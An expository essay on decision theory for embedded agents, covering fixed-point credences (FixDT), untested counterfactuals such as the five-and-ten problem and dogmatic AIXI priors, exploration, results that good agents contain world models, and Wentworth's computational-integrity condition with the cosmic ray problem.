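Some maps have no fixed point. Let X be the statement "the agent's credence in X is below 1/2". A credence below 1/2 makes X true, so the accurate credence would be 1, while a credence of 1/2 or more makes X false, so the accurate credence would be 0. No credence equals the accurate credence that results from holding it, so the agent can't meet the epistemic constraint.

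Demski therefore requires f to be continuous, so that a small change in belief never produces a sudden jump. With one proposition, this guarantees a fixed point. The graph of a continuous map from credences to credences starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must touch the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many propositions if the space of distributions is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges).

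The true map for X does jump, from 1 to 0 at a credence of 1/2. Demski answers that f represents how the agent forms beliefs, and that its continuity reflects a limit on how precisely the agent knows itself. A continuous f can approximate the jump by falling very steeply near 1/2, and the agent then settles on a credence close to 1/2. This belief is accurate according to f, but X is either true or false, so the credence is off by about 1/2. The epistemic constraint guarantees only that a belief agrees with f, so the agent also needs the right f to be accurate about the world.

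### Stable and unstable fixed points

Suppose that when the robot's credence is p, its motor turns on with probability

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Setting f(p) = p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot's credence is 0.6, the motor turns on with probability 0.648. If the robot raises its credence to 0.648, the probability becomes 0.716, and further corrections take it to 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972. A credence that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 in the same way. So 0 and 1 are stable, or attractive, and 1/2 is unstable. The slope of f at 1/2 is 1.5, so each correction multiplies a small error there by about 1.5.

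This doesn't matter if the robot cares only about whether the motor turns on. Its expected utility is then linear in the probability, so either 0 or 1 is at least as good as 1/2. But 1/2 can be best if something else also reacts to the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot kicks a penalty to the left if the motor turns on and to the right otherwise. A goalkeeper who can read its credence dives left with the same probability, f(p), independently of the kick. She saves every shot if that probability is 0 or 1, but if it is 1/2, she dives the wrong way half the time and the robot scores on those kicks.

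Under FixDT, the robot should choose a credence of 1/2. But if its credence is 0.51, it kicks left about 51.5% of the time. If it keeps adjusting its credence to match what happens, the credence drifts towards 1, where the robot predicts its own kicks perfectly and never scores.

### Learning what the agent controls

A robot with the correct f could calculate that 1/2 is a fixed point and go there. But someone would have to give it f unless it could learn how its motor responds. Demski doubts that it can learn this in general, though he stresses that his argument offers reasons for pessimism and is not a proof.

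The robot observes only whether the motor turned on, not f(p) itself, so it can't just fit a curve to values of f(p). Demski supposes that the robot starts with several hypotheses, each a possible map, and uses their weighted average as f. A hypothesis gains weight when it pushes the robot's credence towards what then happens. For example, if the robot's credence is 1/2, a hypothesis that favours 1/3 gains weight when the motor stays off.

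Suppose that one hypothesis is the true map 3p² − 2p³ and another is p/2, which always halves the credence. The robot wants the motor on. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, their average has only one fixed point, at 0. Another fixed point appears only if the true map has at least 80% of the weight. So the robot believes that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither gains or loses weight. The robot could therefore never find out that it can turn on the motor. Estimates of how untaken actions would have turned out can go uncorrected in much the same way.

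If the right hypothesis gets enough weight to bring the robot close to a stable fixed point, experience tends to move it closer. At a credence of 0.9, the motor turns on about 97% of the time, so hypotheses that push the credence up towards 1 gain weight on average. Near an unstable fixed point, the evidence can count against a correct hypothesis. At 0.51, the motor turns on slightly more often than predicted, so a hypothesis that correctly pulls the credence back to 1/2 loses weight. The robot might find the unstable point by trying credences on either side and noticing that the results always push it away, but the epistemic constraint forbids it from adopting credences that it expects to be wrong.

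A reader's review published with *FixDT* argues that stable fixed points may be enough for an agent to learn what it controls. In the review's example, an agent watches two devices without knowing which one it controls and which behaves like a fair coin. If the controllable device has stable fixed points near certainty, its record will come to match the agent's beliefs while the other device's record looks random, so the agent can tell them apart. If those fixed points are unstable, the agent's overall map has only one fixed point, and the agent has no choice to make. The reviewer only sketches the argument, but it makes learning ordinary motor control look feasible.

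Engineers can help by choosing how the motor responds to the robot's credence. A motor that copies the credence exactly is a poor design, because every credence is then a fixed point and none attracts nearby credences. Demski considers an idea from active inference, in which the motor shifts the credence towards better outcomes before acting on it. Only the best actions are then fixed points. But this motor needs information about which outcomes are better, so part of the decision now happens in the motor. At the extreme, the motor might as well select the action with the highest expected utility, which is ordinary decision theory again.

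### Forecasting bank runs

Demski imagines a television network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts can cause or prevent them, because depositors react to the news. Engineers can't redesign that reaction. The network's policy amounts to FixDT. It reports as accurately as it can and, if several forecasts would prove accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers. If they forecast 100 runs, there are 105, and if they then forecast 105, there are about 110. A forecast of no runs would be a fixed point, but an unstable one, because any forecast above zero would start the numbers rising again.

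The network's executives tell the reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10%. If the honest figure is 100, the network reports 90, and there are about 95 runs. If the next honest figure is 95, it reports about 85, and there are about 90 runs. The number of runs now falls each week towards the fixed point that everyone prefers.

This policy gives up calibration, the match between what a forecaster predicts and how often it happens, because the network now publishes figures that its own reporters expect to be too low. Demski asks why anyone should still call such numbers probabilities, since they no longer maximise expected accuracy. Depositors may also notice the policy and adjust the figures back up. If they read 90 as 100, there will be 105 runs, just as before. The bias therefore works only if depositors react to the published number rather than to what they think the reporters really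 believe.

If viewers don't catch on, fewer banks fail. By the usual standard of getting the most utility, the executives have made the winning choice. Defenders of an account that requires accuracy have to count that choice as a failure and explain why a correct forecast is worth the extra bank runs.

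## Accuracy about actions the agent does not take

Counterfactuals are claims about what would happen if an agent took an action that it might not take. The television network finds out each week whether its forecast was right, but an agent gets no such check on its counterfactuals. Wentworth suggested that success might require an accurate model, but noted that this leaves some freedom in how the model handles counterfactuals.

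An agent can correctly predict the results of every action it takes and still be wrong about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent chooses in every round between A, which pays 5, and B, which would pay 10. The agent believes that B would pay 0, so it always chooses A, expects 5 and gets 5. This choice maximises utility according to its model, but the agent gets 5 less than it could each round.

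### Errors that experience never corrects

The agent would behave the same way with any estimate of B below 5, so many different models fit everything it observes. With an estimate above 5, it would try B and correct any error. For example, if it thought B paid 20, it would try B, get 10 and lower its estimate. Experience therefore tends to remove overestimates of untaken actions and leave underestimates in place.

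Bad luck can produce such an underestimate. Suppose B pays 0 or 20 with equal probability, and an agent tries each action once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. Half of these agents will see B pay 0 and never choose it again, although it pays twice as much as A on average.

In 1993, the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described the same situation with several players and called it a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others. Nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, but they may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. Suppose a worker earns 5 and never asks for a raise because she believes her boss would fire her, leaving her with 0. The boss would actually agree and pay her 10, but she keeps her false belief because she never asks. A Nash equilibrium requires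 each player's strategy to be the best reply to what the others would really do, so this is not one. The agent that always chooses A is in the worker's position, except that it faces an environment instead of another player.

People can also exploit untested beliefs. *FixDT* mentions the "futarchy hack". Under futarchy, a proposed form of government, people bet on how well each policy would work, and the government adopts the policy with the best forecast and refunds bets on the others. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. If the bet is large enough, the government rejects the policy and returns the money, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

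### The five-and-ten problem

The agent that always chooses A has a false belief about B. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant describe in detail, the agent relies only on statements it can prove and still takes the smaller sum.

The agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It is a program that knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof, even though it seems that none could exist.

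Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes $5.
2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
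4. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by going through the first three steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself.
6. So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes $5.

The reasoning looks circular but is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and more thought or experience won't change the agent's mind. Requiring the agent to believe only truths doesn't help either, because P is true. The problem arises because the "if" of formal logic doesn't express what would happen if the agent chose differently.

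EDT has a related problem because it evaluates actions using conditional probabilities. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

This problem can remain even if no real agent is certain of what it will do. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same proof for that 95%. If the agent is uncertain about its own action, the conditional probabilities are defined, but they may be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If it learned that it had taken that action, it would expect to need an expensive reset, so the best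 action looks bad to it.

People also have odd beliefs about actions they don't take. Someone who is about to take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does no harm because it is about the worse option. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has an odd belief about the better option, so it takes the $5 and ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

An observer can tell that the agent should take the $10 by replacing it with a program that does and seeing that the universe pays $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this replacement already divides the world into an agent and a universe with a gap where the agent goes. The agent is part of the world and can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent. We can call its counterfactuals inaccurate only by judging them against a division of the world that we supplied.

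### Priors that prevent exploration

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that these failures can occur even in an agent that considers every computable environment. The agent is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment. It updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and we can treat the value of a policy as a weighted average of the rewards it brings.

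Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy, such as "always choose A", and construct what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior gives a lot of weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The rest of the weight goes to an ordinary universal prior, in a ratio of 1 to ε, where ε can be any small positive number.

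Suppose ε is 0.1. The agent then gives the special environment a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the ordinary prior about 9%. If it departs from the policy, it expects a reward of 0 in the first case and at most 1 in the second, so departing is worth at most about 0.09. If it stays with the policy, the rewards are the same in both cases. It therefore stays as long as it expects more than 0.1 from staying. If we divide the payoffs in the first example by 10, A yields 0.5 and B would yield 1, but an agent with this prior that expects 0.5 from A will never try B.

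Evidence can't change the 91% while the agent follows the policy, because the special environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything the agent sees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another version of the proof, in which every environment has a twin that behaves the same way under the policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates.

The dogmatic prior is contrived, and nobody would choose it for a real agent, but it meets the definition of a universal prior, and there is no agreed way to pick out the natural ones. The result also shows that a bad prior can do more lasting harm to choice than to prediction. If a system only predicts a computable sequence, changing its universal prior changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not of those it doesn't take, so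 a bad prior can affect its choices forever.

Requiring Pareto optimality would not exclude such an agent. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards the policy's action at that point and punishes the rival's. "Always choose A" is therefore Pareto optimal. Similarly, no decision theory can do at least as well as all its rivals in every fair problem. The agent could also score well on average if we weighted the environments by its own dogmatic prior.

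### Trying actions at random

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try every action. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action in a small fraction of rounds. Suppose it has a 1% chance of trying B in each round. On average, it first tries B in round 100, after missing out on 495. It then switches to B. If it continues to try A in 1% of rounds, it loses an average of 0.05 per round.

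The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one. The rule also blocks the spurious proof, because the agent can no longer prove that it won't take the $10.

A random trial may still not show what would happen if the agent chose the same action deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants to hire someone who would not steal. A single random theft may go well, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may not think a one-off deserves punishment. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and adopts a policy of stealing,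 the interviewer won't hire it.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the agent's habits but not its random trials. An agent that habitually takes one box gets $1,000,000, or $1,001,000 when a random trial makes it take both. If it therefore makes two-boxing its habit, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000, or nothing when a random trial makes it take one box. Under either habit, the trials make two-boxing look $1,000 better, but switching from one-boxing to two-boxing costs the agent $999,000 per round.

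A random trial changes the agent's act without changing the prediction, which a one-boxer will see as a fault but a causal theorist will not. Exploration provides evidence about counterfactuals, but it favours the causal reading of them.

Other kinds of exploration depend less on chance. Leike and Hutter mention agents that value knowledge and agents that are optimistic about what they have not tried. Another method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would at first disregard the threat of hell about 9% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant report that a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling eventually does as well as possible in a very wide class of environments, if the true environment is among those it considers.

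Any of these methods could be disastrous if the feared outcome is real. If B led to a reward of 0 forever, an agent that tried it once would learn this but could no longer benefit from knowing it. Refusing to try B is a mistake only if B is safe, and the agent can't learn that from experience without taking the risk.

### Reasoning about choices that will not happen

An agent could try to work out what would follow from an action instead of trying it. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses two ways to do this for an agent that has to suppose its program returns something it can't return, as an agent following FDT does.

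One attempt uses a graph of what depends on what, in which the agent sets the output of its own algorithm, as in FDT. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so an agent with the right graph cooperates.

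Nobody knows how to construct the right graph in general. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another physical system, even if it is disguised or written in a different programming language. The agent would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects similar algorithms that never refer to it.

The other attempt uses proofs, so it doesn't need a graph. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some action leads to it, and takes the first action for which it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10 and finds a proof that taking $10 brings $10, because this follows directly from the universe's code.

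If the proof system is consistent, this procedure takes the $10, because it can't find a spurious proof that taking $5 brings $10. Such a proof would exist only if the agent could also prove that it doesn't take $5. But on finding the spurious proof, the agent would take $5, which would contradict what it had proved. The earlier agent's spurious proof made it avoid an action, so nothing exposed the error. This procedure instead takes an action when it proves that the action brings a good outcome, so acting on a spurious proof would make the proof's conclusion false.

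The protection doesn't extend to other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, when High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. Because the program provably never outputs Med, any claim about what would follow if it did can be proved, including that Med would yield 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it reports that Med is the program's best choice. So the procedure can choose well for itself without producing sensible counterfactuals in general.

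The procedure must also determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. A more serious limitation is that the procedure needs proofs of definite outcomes, so it doesn't work when the results of actions are uncertain. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that reasoning about logical implications is the right approach, and they leave open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

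### Estimates that must pass tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't define what an untaken action would have paid. Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. To be a bounded rational inductive agent, it must meet two conditions:

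- **No overestimation:** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage:** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the hypothesis falls so far short of its promises in these tests that the total shortfall grows without limit.

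In the first example, with the payoffs divided by 10, an agent that always chooses A estimates a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis recommends B and promises 0.9. The agent has to test it, and each test gives a reward of 1, which is 0.1 more than promised. The agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually stay at 0.9 or above. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.9, which requires choosing B at least 80% of the time. The same argument applies to hypotheses that promise 0.99 or 0.999, so in the long run the agent almost always chooses B.

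A false belief that B is worthless can no longer keep the agent from trying B, because the agent must test hypotheses that predict a higher payoff. Overly optimistic hypotheses do little harm. If a hypothesis recommends A and predicts a payoff of 0.9, but the actual payoff is 0.4 lower in each test, the agent can test it less and less often. *FixDT* describes this approach as perhaps the best remedy for untested predictions, but does not propose a way to combine it with fixed points.

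Oesterheld and his co-authors also apply the theory to a problem with two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets 0 whenever it chooses the second option, though after taking the first it may seem that it would have got 1 by choosing differently. No agent can always know what each option will give and pick the better one here, because choosing either option makes the other better. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5. A hypothesis that predicts 1 from the second option fails every test, so the agent never has to decide whether it would have got 1 by choosing differently.

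The theory guarantees good results only in the long run, so an agent that meets both conditions can do badly for any finite number of rounds. It includes only the reward from the present decision, so it cannot account for the harm from a test that ruins all later rounds. It also does not specify how agents should treat each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing each other repeatedly can settle into a wide range of outcomes, so in a prisoner's dilemma they could learn to cooperate or to defect.

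### Whether good performance already requires accuracy

The agent that always chooses A fails by the usual standard of getting the most utility, so we don't need a separate condition to count it as a failure. Requiring accurate beliefs about both actions could also be too strict. Suppose another agent always chooses B, knows that B yields 10, and wrongly believes that A yields 0. It would fail this requirement even though it gets the most utility possible, because an agent facing a single repeated choice only has to rank the best action first.

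An agent that has to succeed in many different situations needs to know more. The best-known older result of this kind is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. This is much weaker than the claim people often take the theorem to prove, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

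Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result. They consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables affect each other, and they let the environment change in many ways. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible policy's. If it has no regret under any of the changes, its choices are enough to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

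A simplified case shows how an observer could do this. A doctor has to say whether a patient has a disease, and she scores 1 if she is right and 0 otherwise. Without treatment, 80% of patients have the disease. Now suppose each patient has a probability q, known to the doctor, of having received a treatment that always works. Her best answer changes from "disease" to "no disease" when q passes 37.5%, because (1 − q) × 0.8 then falls below 0.5. An observer who sees her switch at that point can work out the 80%, even if she never mentions it.

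The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much utility varies but not its average. The theorem also makes the demanding requirement that the agent perform well under every local change to the environment's variables. And it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment. For example, the doctor's answer doesn't give anyone the disease, so once she learns the truth, she knows how the other answer would have scored. This assumption removes the difficulty that kept the first agent from learning about B. Richens and Everitt think that it mainly simplifies the proofs and that the results would extend to agents whose decisions do influence the environment.

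Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to change the environment and vary its goals instead. A goal can consist of several subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. Suppose that an agent can achieve every goal of up to n subgoals with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

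√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a button opens a door 80% of the time. The agent can raise its left hand and then aim for the door to open at most 7 times in 10 presses, or raise its right hand and aim for more than 7. The first goal has a 32% chance and the second has 68%, so a good agent raises its right hand. If the threshold is 8 instead of 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it raises its left hand. The agent's switch to its left hand at 8 out of 10 shows that the door opens about 80% of the time.

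With goals of up to 101 subgoals and δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees an estimate within 6 percentage points of the true 80%. Relative to the probability being estimated, the bound is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the error could be almost five times that probability, so a very capable agent can still know little about unlikely results of its actions.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and rules that never change, that the agent can see its full state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no action can trap it permanently in a bad one. The agent must also have a fixed response to each situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to environments that the agent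 sees only in part. The random agents' choices give a less precise estimate, but these agents must still learn about their environment.

Real agents may do well at some goals and badly at others. Richens and colleagues tested this case by training agents on different amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the reconstructed models would be accurate. The models still had small average errors when the agents did well on average.

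These results make a separate accuracy condition largely redundant for an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. Some of those goals require it to press the button, so it can't succeed at all of them while holding a badly wrong belief about what the button does. The agent that never tries B has only one goal, and it can achieve that goal while holding a badly wrong belief about B. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in one step.

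The protection also depends on the agent actually succeeding. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. For such an agent, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. An agent can therefore choose perfectly by its own model, as Wentworth's condition requires, and still have false beliefs about everything it avoids.

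## Whether the intended computation produced the choice

An agent with an accurate model can still choose badly if something disrupts its reasoning. Wentworth's second candidate for success rules this out by requiring the physical process that outputs the agent's choices to be equivalent to a certain program, X. The computation has integrity if the process carries out the intended program.

### What makes a process equivalent to a program

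Suppose X adds two numbers, and a calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048. On the weakest reading of "equivalent", a process is equivalent to X if it gives the same output on this occasion. A broken calculator whose display is stuck at 7336 would pass, and so would the student who decided to study because one mistake cancelled another. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the computation is uncorrupted.

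On a stronger reading, the process must give the same output as X for every input. The stuck calculator fails this standard because it would also show 7336 for 2 + 2. A record of past outputs can't confirm that a process meets the standard, which also covers inputs the process may never receive. Taken strictly, the standard also excludes every physical machine, since some numbers are too long for any calculator and every circuit has some chance of a fault. A workable version has to specify a range of inputs and a tolerable error rate.

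The strictest reading requires the same steps as well. The forum post *Naturalized induction* compares two ways of sorting a list. Insertion sort puts each item in turn into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both always produce the same list, but for 1,000 items insertion sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than about 9,000. The difference matters if an agent has a deadline or, as Soares and Fallenstein suggest, might overheat if it computes too much. Still, requiring the same steps seems too strict for most purposes, since installing a faster sorting method in an agent doesn't corrupt its choices.

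*Naturalized induction* considers a practical test in which a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. The post rejects this test as inadequate because it would count the two sorting methods as the same, even though they might differ in what the post calls their "subjective experiences". That objection matters for identifying which process in the world is the agent, but less for determining whether a fault changed the agent's choice.

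According to the post, there is probably no objective fact about whether a physical process implements an algorithm, since there seems to be no way to test such a claim. But an agent's decision can depend on it. Suppose two similar agents with the same utility function are in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button creates 1 unit of utility, and the second agent's button destroys 50. You know that the first agent is running your program. If the second is running it too, you could be either of them. If you give each possibility a 50% chance, the expected utility of pressing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5, so even CDT recommends not pressing. If the second agent's program is only similar to yours, you must be the first agent, and CDT recommends pressing. EDT recommends not pressing in either case, provided the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

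In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a formal way to decide such questions. Their "bridge transform" takes a hypothesis about computations and physical states and works out, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. This makes the question precise, but someone who doubts that there is a fact to find can still ask why we should adopt this definition rather than another.

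### A program that refers to itself

Wentworth adds that X would itself aim at this kind of success. One of X's goals is therefore that the process choosing the agent's actions be equivalent to X. This looks circular, but it is possible to write such a program. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself. Programmers do this with a technique called quining, which also works in English:

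Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A program can reconstruct its own code in the same way and then use it in further calculations.

By Kleene's theorem, for any computable rule f that takes a program's code and an input, there is a program e whose output for every input x is f(e, x). The rule could be "choose the action with the highest expected utility, where success requires this code to produce the choice". If that rule is computable, some program follows it with its own code in place of "this code". Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the theorem in FDT, where the agent's world model has a variable for the output of the agent's own procedure. They consider the variable harmless because the agent can include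 it without already knowing its value.

The theorem doesn't determine what X should do. If the only requirement is that the agent's choice match X's output, X could be a program that always takes $1 or one that always takes $100, since every program's output matches itself. X also can't decide by running itself to see what it will choose, because each run would start another and none would finish. Integrity therefore can't replace the utility function, which X still needs to prefer one action to another.

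Self-reference doesn't guarantee protection against corruption either. If a fault changes only part of a program, the program might detect that its code no longer matches its stored description. But if the fault replaces the whole program X with another complete program, Y, then Y can reconstruct its own code and check that the process is running Y, and the check will pass. To detect the change, the agent needs a record of X that the fault could not alter.

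### The cosmic ray problem

In 1977, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out that an EDT agent's beliefs about its own action can lead it to do anything, since it can't evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent should never be so certain, because a cosmic ray could strike its brain and change its choice. Soares and Fallenstein answered with the example of an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave the problem definite payoffs.

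In their version, an agent can take $1 or $100. With a very small probability p, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns that this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. The expected values of the two intentions are:

- **Intending to take $100:** (1 − p) × 100 + p × (1 − 1,000) = 100 − 1,099p
- **Intending to take $1:** (1 − p) × 1 + p × (100 − 1,000) = 1 − 901p

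The difference is 99 − 198p, so the agent should intend to take the $100 whenever p is below 1/2. The cost of the check-up cancels because the ray is equally likely whatever the agent intends.

But an EDT agent that compares acts instead of intentions asks what each act would reveal. Let q be the probability it gives to intending to take the $100. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a ray has struck, given that it takes the $100, is

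(1 − q)p / [(1 − q)p + q(1 − p)]

If q is very low, taking the $100 is strong evidence of a fault. The following table uses p = 1%, which is unrealistically high but makes the effect easy to see.

| Probability of intending $100 | Expected value of taking $100 | Expected value of taking $1 | EDT recommends |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | −$400.00 | $0.90 | $1 |
| 5% | −$61.02 | $0.47 | $1 |
| 10% | $16.67 | −$0.12 | $100 |
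| 50% | $90.00 | −$9.00 | $100 |
| 99% | $99.90 | −$499.00 | $100 |

The recommendation changes when q is about 8%. If p were one in a million, the agent would take the $1 only if it believed its chance of intending to take the $100 was below about 1 in 110,000. The problem therefore affects only agents that are almost certain of making the worse choice. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that such an agent's fear is justified, since it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, and it then loses $900 overall. An agent that is almost certain it will take the $100 is equally accurate about itself and ends up $99 richer than the one that takes the $1.

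If X is EDT, an agent that expects to take the $1, and does so without being struck, has the integrity that Wentworth's condition requires. Its prediction is accurate and its program ran correctly, yet it made the worse choice, so requiring integrity as well as accuracy doesn't fix the problem. FixDT's rule of choosing the best self-consistent belief would fix it, because expecting to take the $100 is also self-consistent and is better.

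Agents that follow CDT or FDT avoid the problem by holding the probability of a ray fixed when they compare the options. If someone warned them that they take the $100 only when a ray has struck, they would take it anyway and prove the warning false. EDT doesn't tell the agent which beliefs about its own choice to start with, though a defender of EDT can reasonably ask why any agent would start out almost certain that it will take the smaller sum.

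### Acts, attempts and outputs

The EDT agent goes wrong because it treats taking the $100 as an option, although the agent can only try to take the money. If its options are intentions, the expected values are 100 − 1,099p and 1 − 901p, and EDT recommends the $100 as long as the agent assigns each intention some probability.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) considers more generally what an agent's options are. He is almost sure that he could raise his arms, but there is a small chance that he is a brain in a vat with no arms. If raising his arms were an option, it would look attractive because it implies that he isn't a brain in a vat, but not wanting to be a brain in a vat is no reason to raise one's arms. Trying to raise them is a better candidate for an option, since it doesn't imply success.

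This works for a ray that strikes after the agent has decided. If a ray reverses the decision itself, deciding to take the $100 can be evidence of a fault, and the same problem returns. Schwarz also points out that people can be unsure what they have decided, and that ordinary descriptions of decisions are often too vague. For example, a marksman controls his posture in thousands of slightly different ways, but he could not describe the differences between them.

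Schwarz bases his own proposal on a robot whose motor system receives commands. One command usually moves the robot left, but a wall or a slippery floor may stop it. He represents each command by a label that doesn't describe anything in the world. The robot learns the probability of each movement given each label, perhaps 80% for moving left and 20% for staying put, and revises these probabilities if it learns that the floor is slippery. It chooses the label with the highest expected utility. An agent in the cosmic ray problem could learn that one label leads to the $100 with probability 1 − p. Its world model would then include the chance of failure, so the agent would not need a separate success condition.

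The proposal still assumes that the agent can choose any of its labels. Schwarz imagines a demon who detects a decision to turn left and causes a decision to turn right instead, and vice versa. An agent with good reason to turn left will then decide to turn right. Schwarz prefers to exclude such cases and apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions. This makes integrity a precondition for asking whether an agent chose rationally, not part of what makes the choice rational.

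Schwarz sees a difficulty with this restriction. Suppose an agent merely suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. Her suspicion seems to be a reason against doing so. But if she completes the decision, there can't have been a demon, so the expected utility of that decision doesn't include the danger. He may therefore have to exclude agents who only suspect that they lack control, which would leave out anyone who takes seriously the possibility that her own reasoning is faulty.

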